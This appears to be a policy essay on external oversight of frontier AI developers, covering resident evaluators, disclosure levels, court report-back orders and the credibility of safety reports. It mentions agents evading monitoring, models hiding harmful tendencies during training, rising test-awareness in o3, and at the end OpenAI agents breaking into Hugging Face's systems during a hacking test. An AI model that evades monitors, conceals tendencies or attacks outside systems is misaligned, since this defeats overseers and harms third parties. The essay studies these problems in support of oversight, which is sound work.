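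METR had unusual control over publication. The four companies gave it non-public information, but it didn't need their approval to publish. Of the five decisions, METR controlled the questions and publication, while the companies controlled access and whether to take part.

According to Charnock and colleagues, METR acknowledges that its report omits some supporting context without marking each omission. This is a significant weakness, because a reader who finds a conclusion thinly supported can't tell whether METR had little evidence or left some of it out. The Illinois law will be stricter, since it will require developers to explain their redactions.

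### Evaluators who stay

Charnock and colleagues think short visits aren't enough, because developers keep changing their models, tools and monitoring. They recommend that evaluators be present continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents. At a minimum, the evaluators would examine how the developer monitors its agents, what it prevents them from doing, and whether its models have harmful tendencies.

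Access during training is especially useful for studying those tendencies. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3, in which the share of cases where the model remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. An evaluator who saw only a late version would see the higher figure but not the increase, and so might not think to ask which part of the training caused it. A model might also show a harmful tendency halfway through training and then learn to hide it, and tests on the final version could then miss it.

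Other industries already have resident inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at each American nuclear plant, and federal bank examiners maintain a continuous presence at the largest banks. These are government inspectors with legal powers, and a plant can't ask them to leave, whereas an evaluator at an AI company is there by invitation. Dario Amodei has promised evaluators desks, laptops and "ongoing access" at Anthropic, but no law would prevent the company from ending the arrangement.

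There may not be enough evaluators to place them at developers year-round. Five developers hosting two evaluators each would need ten person-years of work annually, more than 150 times what METR put into its pilot at Anthropic. The evaluators would have to understand frontier models well enough to challenge the staff who build them, and most people with that knowledge can probably earn more at a developer. Until there are more evaluators, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic visits that last as long as the work requires, though not as an equal substitute.

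Evaluators who stay for a long time may also become less critical. After a year of working alongside the developer's staff, they may find it hard to write that a coworker's monitoring system is inadequate. The developer and the evaluation organization could agree to rotate the evaluators, but each newcomer would need weeks or months to learn the company's systems. A better remedy may be for others in the evaluation organization, who have never worked at the developer, to review the findings periodically. They would be less likely to excuse a fault because they like the person responsible.

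Evaluators who attend meetings and read internal messages will also come across trade secrets unrelated to their task. The developer can reduce the risk of leaks by issuing company laptops, logging what evaluators open and forbidding them to take copies. These measures are harder to enforce on someone working remotely, which is a strong reason to conduct assessments on the premises. But if the developer also controls the evaluators' notes, it could make it difficult for them to support a conclusion that embarrasses the developer.

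Sharing incident reports and board minutes with outsiders also carries a legal risk for developers, because courts may then be able to demand those documents more easily. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance how to respond to such demands. They also recommend a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. Without it, a small nonprofit might drop a finding to avoid a dispute with a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

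### Four levels of disclosure

The public benefits directly from an embedded assessment only if it can read about the result. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of disclosure. The examples below are for an imaginary assessment of whether a developer's monitoring would catch harmful actions by its agents.

| Level | What the public might read |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | Nothing, not even that the assessment took place |
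| Statement | "We examined the company's monitoring system from May 4 to May 22." |
| Summary report | "The system missed some harmful actions. We couldn't inspect live logs. We recommend two repairs." |
| Detailed report | "We attempted 200 harmful actions of eight kinds, and the system missed 31. Most of these were of one kind, described below. One of the two repairs is still unfinished." |

A bare statement may be worse than nothing if readers take it as a sign of approval. The evaluators in this example could have found that the monitoring system didn't work at all, and the statement would read the same. A summary gives the conclusion, but readers have to trust the evaluators' judgment because they can't see how many attempts it was based on or how difficult they were.

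Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, which matches California's default schedule for summaries of internal-use risks. Each report should list the recommendations that the developer hasn't yet carried out, so that readers of the next report can see whether the developer has since acted on them.

Preparing a detailed report and agreeing on redactions might take a small team of evaluators several weeks each quarter, leaving them less time to look for new problems. A sensible compromise might be a full report twice a year, with a short update on findings and repairs in the other two quarters. Charnock and colleagues don't propose this, and they would probably object that serious faults can appear and disappear within six months.

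A developer could also ask for an exit clause that lets it block publication of the findings, as long as the evaluators could still disclose the purpose and dates of their visit. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part. But developers would probably use it when the findings were bad, so the detailed reports that reached the public would mostly be favorable. Charnock and colleagues recommend a guarantee that developers can't block publication.

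### Taking a concern further

Some findings are too urgent for a quarterly report. Evaluators who discover that agents can evade monitoring should tell someone who can act that day, and they need to know whom to contact if that person does nothing. Charnock and colleagues describe four possible arrangements, from no formal procedure to a right to go to the government.

They recommend that evaluators first take their findings to a senior employee who is formally accountable for the response, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. This would prevent the team that built a faulty system from quietly shelving the report. But that employee works for the company and may lack the authority to delay a profitable release. Serious or unresolved concerns would therefore go to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

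This works only if the board is willing to overrule management and the evaluators know when they may approach it. Charnock and colleagues don't specify which problems are serious enough to take to the board. The parties could settle part of this in advance by setting a deadline, for example by agreeing that any fault rated severe goes to the board if it is still unrepaired after 14 days. The evaluators then wouldn't have to decide during a disagreement with management whether the problem was serious enough to go to the board.

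Reporting to the government would be the last resort, for cases such as an imminent threat to safety or a likely violation of the law. The evaluators would send officials a largely unredacted account written for the purpose. Charnock and colleagues treat this as a later step because companies might refuse to host evaluators who could report them. That concern is fair while the arrangements are voluntary. However, until evaluators can report to the government, their main remaining option when a board ignores a severe fault is to publish, and they shouldn't publicly describe a fault that attackers could exploit.

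In California, an evaluator could presumably use the public channel for reporting critical safety incidents. Many serious faults wouldn't count as critical safety incidents, though, and an evaluator who had signed a confidentiality agreement might fear a lawsuit. SB 53's whistleblower rules don't protect outside evaluators. Until the law changes, evaluators should insist that their confidentiality agreements allow them to report to the authorities.

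## Orders to report back: court practice and regulatory equivalents

A report-back order imposes a duty on a defendant, requires dated reports on how the defendant is performing it, and leaves the court free to act on those reports. American judges have used such orders for decades to desegregate schools and reform prisons, and some regulators have similar powers. If a company's internal evaluators tell the board that a promised test never took place, the board may do nothing, whereas a court can require the company to explain. No court seems to have used a report-back order yet to supervise the evaluation of a frontier model.

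### How such an order works

Suppose a court finds that the developer with 14 of its 20 promised evaluations complete has broken its framework. The order would start with a duty specific enough that two readers would agree on whether the developer had met it, such as "finish the six evaluations listed in the schedule, on the version released to customers" rather than "improve testing." The developer would then have perhaps a month to file a plan showing who will run each test and when. Because it proposes the dates itself, it can't easily complain later that they were unrealistic.

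After that, the developer files periodic reports comparing its progress with the plan. The other side, usually the regulator or group that sued, comments on each report, and a court-appointed monitor or expert checks the claims against the developer's records. If a serious dispute remains, the judge holds a hearing, where lawyers can question the developer's staff under oath. The judge can then change the dates, add duties, or impose a penalty for contempt. The order should also state what will end it, such as the expert's confirmation that all six evaluations are complete.

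If the court instead sets an ordinary deadline of September 30 and closes the case, somebody outside the company has to notice that the developer missed it, gather evidence and start new proceedings, perhaps before a judge who has never heard of the model. Under a report-back order, the developer has to disclose the delay itself, and sooner, because its June report will show that the work is behind schedule. Failing to file a report is also a separate breach that is easy to prove. The judge can adapt the order too. If one of the six tests turns out to be faulty, she can let the developer substitute another without ending the case.

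### South Africa's social grants

The best-documented example is a South African case about social grants. In 2013 South Africa's Constitutional Court held that the South African Social Security Agency had unlawfully awarded a private company, Cash Paymaster Services, the contract to pay the country's social grants. The court left the contract in force so that payments wouldn't stop, and in 2014 it ordered the agency to seek new bids and submit a status report every quarter. In November 2015 the agency reported that it would not choose a new contractor and would instead pay the grants itself from April 2017. The court found this report compliant and ended its supervision.

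The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Black Sash Trust v Minister of Social Development and Others* (2017) records that the manager in charge of the project knew by April 19, 2016 that the agency would miss its deadline. Several lawyers warned the agency that it was in trouble and should approach the court. It applied on February 28, 2017, a month before the contract expired, and tried to withdraw the application the next day. When the judges asked who had decided not to inform them, the agency replied that nobody had. Officials had discussed the timing of a report, and the chief executive had changed several times in the meantime.

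The agency and the responsible minister argued that they no longer had a duty to inform the court after it ended its supervision. The court called this "disingenuous and incorrect", because the duty had never lapsed. But because no report was due on a fixed date, officials could put off an embarrassing disclosure for ten months without anyone having to decide to conceal it. A developer that has fallen behind on a test could easily delay disclosure in the same way.

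The court heard the new case, brought by the campaign group Black Sash Trust, on March 15, 2017, and issued its order two days later. It extended the contract for a year and required the minister and the agency to report under oath every three months. Each report had to cover the steps they had taken, the next steps and their dates, and whether they had met earlier dates. If they had missed any, they had to explain why and what they would do about it. They also had to report any material change immediately. The court had the country's Auditor-General and outside experts evaluate the agency's work and file their own quarterly reports. The court appointed the experts and allowed the parties to nominate candidates.

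This second set of reports soon proved useful. The experts' first report warned that Cash Paymaster Services might still be paying grants after April 2018, and questioned whether the Post Office could replace it. The Citizen's *Expert panel warns of extension to the CPS and Sassa contract* adds that the agency had missed four self-imposed deadlines since August for signing a deal with the Post Office. In November the court made the reports monthly, ordered the agency to give the experts the documents they asked for, and demanded a detailed plan and a contingency plan by December 8. In February 2018 the experts filed a special report accusing officials of withholding crucial information, and asked the President to move grant payments to the Treasury, according to the Mail & Guardian's *President must move grant payment to Treasury to ensure payment* (2018). Newspapers covered these findings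 while there was still time to act on them.

The court found it harder to punish the agency than to change its duties. In February 2018 the agency asked the court to let the old contractor make cash payments for another six months. The agency's lawyer told the judges on March 6 that the contingency plan didn't exist, according to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's judgment in *South African Social Security Agency and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2018). Three days later the agency filed a report that contained one. The judges found the agency's explanation for the delay "neither candid nor complete" and inferred that it wanted to force them to grant the extension. They granted it anyway, because about 2.8 million people might otherwise have gone without their grants, and made the agency pay the costs of the case.

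A developer could benefit from its customers' dependence in the same way. Once hospitals and businesses rely on a model, a judge will hesitate to take it off the market over a late test. The threat is much more credible before release, which is a good reason to seek such an order early.

Individuals proved easier to punish than the agency. Other officials' sworn statements suggested that the minister, Bathabile Dlamini, hadn't told the court about teams she had set up to work on the takeover and report directly to her. A retired judge, who investigated as a referee with the parties' agreement, concluded that she had withheld the information because she feared being held personally liable for costs. In *Black Sash Trust v Minister of Social Development and Others* (2018), the Constitutional Court of South Africa ordered her to pay 20% of the campaign groups' costs herself and asked prosecutors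 to consider a perjury charge. A magistrate convicted her in 2022. Similarly, an executive who signs an AI developer's report under oath takes a personal risk that she wouldn't take by approving a misleading blog post.

By October 2018 the experts were reporting that the agency had made a "concerted effort" to move recipients to the Post Office's bank and had approved 6.7 million of them for payment there, though serious logistical problems remained (News24's *Sassa makes concerted effort to transfer beneficiaries but still faces challenges* (2018)).

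This history is decent evidence for keeping a case open, since the same court dealt with the same agency with and without supervision. The comparison isn't clean, because the 2017 crisis also brought publicity and political pressure. The first period of supervision was also weak, because the court relied on the agency's account of its readiness, with no experts to check it, and ended supervision based on a promise. The independent check probably mattered more than the number of reports.

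The part of the order about profits went badly. Cash Paymaster Services had to file an audited statement of its profits within 30 days of the contract's end and give the agency's auditors "unfettered access" to its financial information. In 2021, the court had to order the company and two accounting firms to hand over missing documents (Constitutional Court of South Africa, *Case CCT48/17* (2021)). It set the repayable profit at about R81 million in April 2026. By then the company was in liquidation, with about R50 million in uncontroversial assets and much larger debts (Constitutional Court of South Africa, *Case CCT 48/18* (2026)). Freedom Under Law, the campaign group that pursued the money, put the wait for finality at 12 years in *FUL welcomes Constitutional Court judgment in social grants case* (2026). The expert panel's remit covered the payment of grants and the search for a new system,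 but not the company's profits, so nobody reported every three months on whether the auditors were getting the documents.

### Facebook's two orders

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, settled charges that Facebook had deceived its users about their privacy. Its order required Facebook to file a compliance report within 90 days, run a comprehensive privacy program, and hire an outside professional to assess that program. The first assessment covered 180 days, and later ones were to cover two years each, for 20 years. The assessor needed the FTC's approval, but the agency automatically received only the first assessment. Facebook kept the rest and had ten days to produce one if the agency asked.

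PricewaterhouseCoopers, the accounting firm, assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that they were operating effectively enough. During that period, Facebook had learned that an app developer had passed the data of millions of users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Press reports made the scale of this widely known only in March 2018, and a redacted copy of the assessment became public the following month. PricewaterhouseCoopers had largely checked whether the controls that Facebook's management described were in place, which is a narrower check than whether users' data was safe.

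Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, which took effect in April 2020.

| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the assessment | Left largely to the assessor's professional standards | The assessor's own fact-gathering, sampling and testing; it may not rely primarily on management's assertions |
| Who hears from the assessor | Facebook, and the FTC on request after the first assessment | The FTC, and every quarter a committee of independent directors |
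| Who answers personally | Nobody in particular | The chief executive and compliance officers, who must certify compliance every quarter |
| The FTC's access between assessments | Further reports and documents on request | Also sworn testimony and other tools normally available only in a lawsuit |

The tougher check seems to have found more problems. In May 2023 the FTC proposed tightening the order again, partly because the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program. Meta, formerly Facebook, challenged the changes in court. One company's history can't prove that the new rules led to the better findings, because the program had also changed. But the mistake of 2012 would be easy to repeat in AI. An auditor who checks only that a developer's cyber tests match its description of them may never learn that the tests were too easy.

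The FTC also shows that an agency can use its own order to supervise a company for years. The FTC still needed a settlement or a contested case to obtain that order, and a federal judge had to approve the 2019 settlement. The public learned little from the assessments either way.

### Monthly reports from Google

A more recent antitrust case uses a much faster reporting schedule. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, persuaded a jury in December 2023 that Google had broken competition law in running its Android app store. In July 2026 the two companies accepted the judge's terms for a three-year injunction. The judge said he wanted monthly reports and that there was "no time to waste" in starting to monitor the injunction (Law360's *'No Time To Waste' On Google Antitrust Reports, Judge Says*).

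If he gets monthly reports for the full three years, he will have about 36, compared with one or two assessments on Facebook's two-year cycle. Monthly reporting makes sense when a breach does damage every day, as an unfair app store rule can, and it could suit the repair of a dangerous fault in a model already in use. But for an evaluation that takes four months, most monthly reports would be nearly empty.

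Epic's involvement matters as much as the schedule. Epic runs its own app store, understands the technology and loses money if Google cheats, so it has good reason to read the reports closely. An earlier version of the injunction, from 2024, provided for a three-person committee to handle technical disputes. Each company would pick one member, and those two would pick the third. In a case about a late evaluation, the other side would probably be a state attorney general with few people who can read a test log. A competing developer could read one, but might want to see it for the wrong reasons. An expert would therefore have to do more of the checking that Epic can do itself.

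### Two cases about AI companies

On September 28, 2026, Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, asked a state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, as part of a lawsuit the state filed in June. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports his view that the company can't properly regulate its own technology. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, the injunction would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without "independent third-party guardrails and approval". It would also ban the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and limit how it describes the product's safety.

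*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state cites as evidence the Hugging Face attack, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempts to hack American government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. The state also cites OpenAI's own calls for regulation, describing its motion as "a rare request for an injunction where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it". OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and that rules should apply to the whole industry.

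Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, published in late October, describes the motion without mentioning a ruling. It isn't clear whether the court has ruled since.

The request to bar development goes much further than a report-back order. It is also less useful in one respect, because the press accounts of the motion don't mention who would approve a model, what standard they would apply, or when the restriction would end. Florida's rules of procedure require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, so a judge would have to specify much of this before granting it. She might also doubt that a Florida court should control work done mostly in California, though that objection applies less to the requests about children in Florida.

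A narrower order could build on OpenAI's statement that it would resume training only when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI alone decides when it is confident. A court could instead require OpenAI to file a description of the safeguards 30 days before resuming, let an expert try to defeat them, and hear both sides on the result. This would leave the company free to develop models while telling the public something about the safeguards.

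In the other case, the government had to report and an AI company benefited. On March 26, 2026, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the government from designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defense work. MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026) summarises the government's April status report. The Department of Defense had sent a memorandum to its senior leaders on April 2. Other agencies had "notified and distributed a copy" of the injunction to their staff. The department added that it would continue moving from Anthropic to other suppliers.

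The report showed that officials had sent out the order quickly, but this is weak evidence that contracting officers then stopped treating Anthropic as a risk. The decision to continue moving to other suppliers doesn't prove a breach, since blocking a designation doesn't force a department to keep buying a product. But Anthropic could ask the judge to examine that decision, and without the report it might have learned of it much later. A developer ordered to finish an evaluation could similarly report that it had "informed all relevant teams" when nobody had run the test.

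### What regulators can do without a court

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with a developer. If the developer then offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the European Commission can make them binding by formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

The Commission may give up too much by making that declaration. A court that issues a report-back order keeps the case open, while the Commission closes its case when it accepts the commitments. EU competition law has a similar procedure, but it expressly lets the Commission reopen a case if the company breaks its commitments, the facts change materially, or the company supplied misleading information. Article 93 has no such clause. The Commission would still have its general powers to demand information and evaluate models, but it should write reporting dates and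 an independent check into the commitments before accepting them, since the Act requires neither.

Article 93 also may not cover a test that is merely late. The commitments concern "mitigation measures", and an evaluation assesses a risk without reducing it. The Commission could argue that the evaluation is needed to choose the right safeguards. A developer eager to settle probably wouldn't contest this, but one that wanted to delay might.

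British financial regulators have a more practical tool, which they can use without a judge or a finding that a firm broke the law. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they can require a report on a bank or other regulated firm from a "skilled person", such as an accountant or a technology specialist. The regulator sets the scope and either approves the firm's choice of skilled person or appoints one itself. The firm pays in both cases. The firm's suppliers must help the skilled person, who can speak to the regulator directly. If the first report finds faults, the regulator can order another to check whether the firm has fixed them.

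An AI regulator would find it especially useful to choose the scope of a report. It could ask a specialist one narrow question, such as whether a developer tested the version it released, and get an answer in weeks. The public might not see the answer, however. The Financial Conduct Authority commissioned such a report on Royal Bank of Scotland's treatment of struggling small businesses and initially published only summaries. A parliamentary committee published the full text in February 2018.

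The power currently reaches AI developers only indirectly. Regulators could require a bank that uses a frontier model to commission a review of how it does so. If the Treasury designated a developer as a critical supplier to the financial sector, regulators could also order a review of the developer, but only in connection with its services to that sector. A law extending the idea to frontier evaluations would be fairly easy to draft, since it would need only a regulator, a right to choose the specialist, and a rule on publication.

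### An order for a late evaluation

Suppose the developer has released its model without finishing the cyber evaluation it promised in its framework. A court, or the parties in a settlement, could adopt terms like these illustrative ones, which no court has issued.

> 1. The developer shall complete the cyber evaluation described in section 4 of its framework, on the version of the model it now offers to customers.
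> 2. By day 30, the developer shall file a plan giving the date of each step, the staff responsible, and the result it would treat as dangerous. The court will appoint an expert from names proposed by both sides, at the developer's expense.
> 3. By day 90, a senior officer shall report under oath which steps are complete, which are late and why. The developer shall report any material change to the plan within three business days of learning of it.
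> 4. By day 180, the developer shall report the result and any repairs, and give the expert the complete test records.
> 5. Within 14 days of each filing, the expert shall report on whether the records support it, and the Attorney General may comment. The court will hold a hearing if either disputes a material claim.
> 6. The developer shall publish each report on the day of filing. It may withhold details that would help an attacker, but not the status of a step or the existence of a failed test. The expert shall state whether any redaction affects the conclusions.
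> 7. If the evaluation is incomplete on day 180, the court may have an outside evaluator finish it at the developer's expense, or restrict access to the model's cyber abilities until it is finished.
> 8. Supervision ends when the expert confirms that the evaluation is complete and that any repairs work. Otherwise it ends after 18 months, unless the court gives reasons for an extension.

A bad result isn't a breach of these terms, because penalising it would give the developer an incentive to run an easy test. The court would penalise lateness or dishonesty, and leave what the developer must do about a dangerous model to the framework and the regulator. Paragraph 8 would require the court to keep supervising until the work is done, because in 2015 the South African court ended its supervision after reading only a plan.

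A California court might doubt that SB 53 lets it impose these requirements, because the law's enforcement section provides for civil penalties and doesn't mention injunctions. The Attorney General could try to use the state's general law against unfair business practices, which allows injunctions. A settlement would avoid this problem, and a developer might prefer submitting dated reports to facing a public trial about its testing.

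### Whether courts are suited to the job

Judges know little about AI evaluation, but much of this work doesn't require them to. Anyone can see whether a report arrived on time, and an expert can quickly establish which version of a model the logs refer to. It is harder to decide whether a completed test was demanding enough, especially if two experts disagree. American federal judges can appoint their own expert or a "special master" to investigate such disputes, much as the South African court used a retired judge. In the dispute over Cash Paymaster's profits, however, the parties considered a referee but dropped the idea because of practical and administrative difficulties. The judge's job will be much easier if the framework defines what counts as an adequate test.

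Slowness is a more serious problem. The South African judges decided an emergency case in two days, but Google's judge was still preparing to start monitoring more than two and a half years after the jury's verdict. By then a developer might have replaced the model several times. An order covering only one named version could become pointless before the first report, so orders should also cover any successor the developer releases before completing the test. Proving the breach and hearing appeals cause most of the delay, which a settlement would avoid. Even so, courts are better at making a developer finish a neglected evaluation or repair than at stopping an imminent dangerous release.

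The cost of supervision looks modest beside what is at stake. Marianne Thamm, writing in *Daily Maverick*, reported that the agency expected to pay R2 million for the ten-member South African panel, or about 12 South African cents for each of the 17 million people who receive grants. A single expert checking one evaluation would need a few weeks at each stage, which a company that can afford to train a frontier model can easily pay for. The developer's own staff time might cost more, particularly if the same engineers must run the test and write the reports. That is another reason to avoid monthly reports on a slow evaluation.

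Supervision can also outlast its purpose. Some American school districts have remained under desegregation orders for half a century, and Facebook's first order was meant to last 20 years. A long order may be reasonable for a privacy program that a company runs permanently, but a late evaluation is a single task. If the order had a fixed expiry date, whoever wanted an extension would have to justify it. The South African judges warned that their remedy was near the limits of their power and suited only exceptional cases, but they were supervising a government ministry. Supervising a private company doesn't raise the same separation-of-powers problems.

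Reporting that becomes routine is probably the hardest problem to prevent. After a few uneventful reports, the developer's lawyers will reuse the previous text, the regulator will stop commenting, and the expert will check the same easy items. This can lead to results like PricewaterhouseCoopers' clean assessment of Facebook. More frequent reports would tend to make the problem worse. The expert could instead pick a few test runs at random from the complete records, without telling the developer in advance which ones, and rerun them. Publishing the reports would also help, since a virologist or security researcher with no role in the case might notice an error that the judge and both sides missed.

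## How the author of a report affects its credibility

Citizens who can't inspect a developer's test records will often judge a report by its author. They may trust an outside laboratory more than the developer, and a regulator more than either. This shortcut is sensible, but it doesn't distinguish how often an author's reports are right (reliability) from how readily people believe them (perceived credibility). A developer could write a careful and honest report that nobody believes. PricewaterhouseCoopers had a high reputation, but its clean assessment of Facebook's privacy controls missed the problem people cared about.

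A report's credibility depends on its author's stake in the result, knowledge of AI evaluation, and access to the model and records, and on what the author would lose if the report were proved wrong. A developer has the best knowledge and access, and the strongest stake in a good result. A false statement could do it serious harm, but only if someone is able to expose it. A small evaluation laboratory has less access, but its business depends mostly on its reputation. Readers usually know who wrote a report and sometimes who paid for it. They seldom know how much access the developer gave the author, so they probably give too much weight to the author's stake in the result and too little to its access.

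### What a pass or a fail is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a report should change a reader's mind. For a report that a model has passed, it is:

P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) ÷ [P(pass | safe) × P(safe) + P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

The left side is the probability that a model is safe, given that the author passed it. The right side combines the overall share of models that are safe with the rates at which the author passes safe and unsafe models.

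The numbers here are invented, because nobody has measured these rates for AI developers or their assessors. Suppose that 70% of new models are safe. A developer passes 99% of the safe models and 60% of the unsafe ones, while an independent assessor passes 95% of the safe models and 20% of the unsafe ones. By the rule, the probability that a model is safe if the developer passes it is 0.693 ÷ (0.693 + 0.180), or 79%. The table shows the same calculations for 1,000 models, 700 of them safe.

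| | Developer | Independent assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models passed | 693 | 665 |
| Unsafe models passed | 180 | 60 |
| Chance that a passed model is safe | 79% | 92% |
| Safe models failed | 7 | 35 |
| Unsafe models failed | 120 | 240 |
| Chance that a failed model is unsafe | 94% | 87% |

When the developer reports a pass, a reader's confidence that the model is safe should rise only from 70% to 79%, because the developer passes most unsafe models too. A reported fail is strong evidence that the model is unsafe, because the developer hardly ever fails a safe one. A developer's admission can therefore be stronger evidence than an outsider's criticism. American courts use similar reasoning when they allow some second-hand statements as evidence because the speaker would be unlikely to have made them if they were false.

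The assessor still catches more of the unsafe models, 240 of the 300 compared with the developer's 120, so a reader who relied only on the developer's admissions would miss most of them. The developer's fail is stronger evidence than the assessor's here because the developer fails only 1% of safe models. If it failed 2.5% of them, the two fails would be equally strong evidence, and above that the developer's would be weaker. An admission is also evidence only of the fault admitted, and a company could admit a small fault to make the rest of its report look candid.

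If the developer and the assessor both pass the same model and their mistakes are unrelated, the second report raises the probability that the model is safe from 79% to 95%. But if the assessor worked from test logs that the developer supplied, a faulty log would mislead them both. In the extreme case, where the assessor just repeats the developer's verdict, the probability stays at 79%.

### When the client pays

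The invented assessor is much stricter than the developer, but a real one might not be if the developer chose and paid it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides the best evidence on this, from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there had to hire and pay an auditor, who measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different scheme for two years.

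In the new scheme, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and in the second year also tied their pay to accuracy. Engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of these plants, and also at plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in the two groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, which are soot and dust. In the repeat measurements, 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain by carelessness. Under the new scheme, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. The difference also appeared when the researchers compared reports by the same auditors under both sets of rules, so the rules seem to have mattered more than the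 auditors' characters. The plants in the new scheme then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

The Illinois audits will resemble the old system in Gujarat, because the developer will choose and pay its auditor. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result should help somewhat, but nobody will routinely repeat a sample of the auditor's work. Illinois could pay a second evaluator to redo one randomly chosen part of each audit, for a small fraction of the cost of the full audit.

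The experiment tested the changes largely as a package, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the repeat visits. Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety, because engineers with the right instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney, while competent evaluators may disagree about whether a cyber test was demanding enough. And random assignment works less well with five developers and a few auditors than with hundreds of plants.

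Medical research has more evidence on how funding relates to results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), published by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical studies, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by funding source. Industry-funded studies were 27% more likely than independent studies to report favorable results on effectiveness. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported favorable results, about 64 of every 100 industry-funded studies would. Industry-funded studies were also 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions, and their conclusions matched their own results less often.

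The industry studies were no worse on most standard measures of quality, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who was getting which treatment. A checklist of good methods would not have revealed the difference. The funder may have compared its drug with a weak alternative, or left disappointing trials unpublished. Some of the difference could be innocent, because companies have good reason to fund trials of drugs they expect to work. An AI developer has the same opportunities. It could choose a cyber test on which its model is likely to look safe, run it impeccably and report it in full, and the report would still score well under a reporting standard such as STREAM.

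### Lenient regulators

A regulator isn't selling the product it assesses, but regulators can differ considerably in how strict they are. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) measures this difference among examiners of American banks. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so the same bank faces both within a few years and can't choose the more lenient one.

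Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported more bad loans when federal examiners were in charge, which suggests that firms report more honestly to strict examiners. Where federal and state examiners differed more, more banks failed, and banks were slower to repay the aid they had received in the financial crisis.

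The researchers attributed the gap partly to state examiners' concern for the local economy and to some extent to differences in resources. They found no support for the popular theory that examiners are lenient because they hope for jobs at the banks. Concern for the local economy could also matter in California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters and pay a lot of tax. An honest state official there could still hesitate to write a finding that might hurt a major local employer. No American state yet rates frontier models, so this is only a reason to watch for leniency. If a state agency and the EU's AI Office ever assess the same models, comparing their verdicts over a few years would show whether one is consistently more lenient.

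### Whom the public believes

There is little direct evidence on whom the public trusts to report on AI safety, and most surveys measure related attitudes instead. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. These figures don't show whose reports would change people's views. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is slightly more relevant. It found that about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and nearly as many doubted that companies would develop and use it responsibly.

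The most relevant survey may be *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*, which Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington nonprofit, published in 2025. Roughly seven in ten Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, about half wanted the government to do it, and fewer than four in ten wanted the companies to do it; respondents could evidently favor more than one tester. The question was about who should run the tests, which isn't quite the same as whose report people would believe. It also didn't define "independent", so a respondent might have imagined a university laboratory with full access when the actual tester was a contractor with two weeks and a limited budget.

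*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim et al., 2012) gives a better idea of how readers use an author's identity. The researchers sent American physicians summaries of invented drug trials, varying the trials' quality and who had paid for them, and 269 physicians replied. The odds that a physician would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. The physicians noticed differences in quality, but they marked down rigorous company trials just as they did sloppy ones.

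If citizens read AI reports in the same way, a developer gains less credibility than it should from careful work, and an evaluator may gain too much from being called "independent". Physicians are trained to read evidence, so the general public might rely on the author's identity even more. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by showing people otherwise identical summaries of a cyber test, varying the verdict and whether the summary is attributed to a developer, a regulator or an outside laboratory. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on frontier models.

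### Three accounts of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Three parties investigated and published their findings, which makes this the best available case for comparing authors. Hugging Face, the victim, published its account on July 29. The account contained specific evidence from the company's systems, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On August 26 OpenAI published its own 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research published a joint 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

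| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Events from May to July, missed warnings and planned repairs | The agents' behavior, mostly from July 7 to 13 | The break-in to its own systems |
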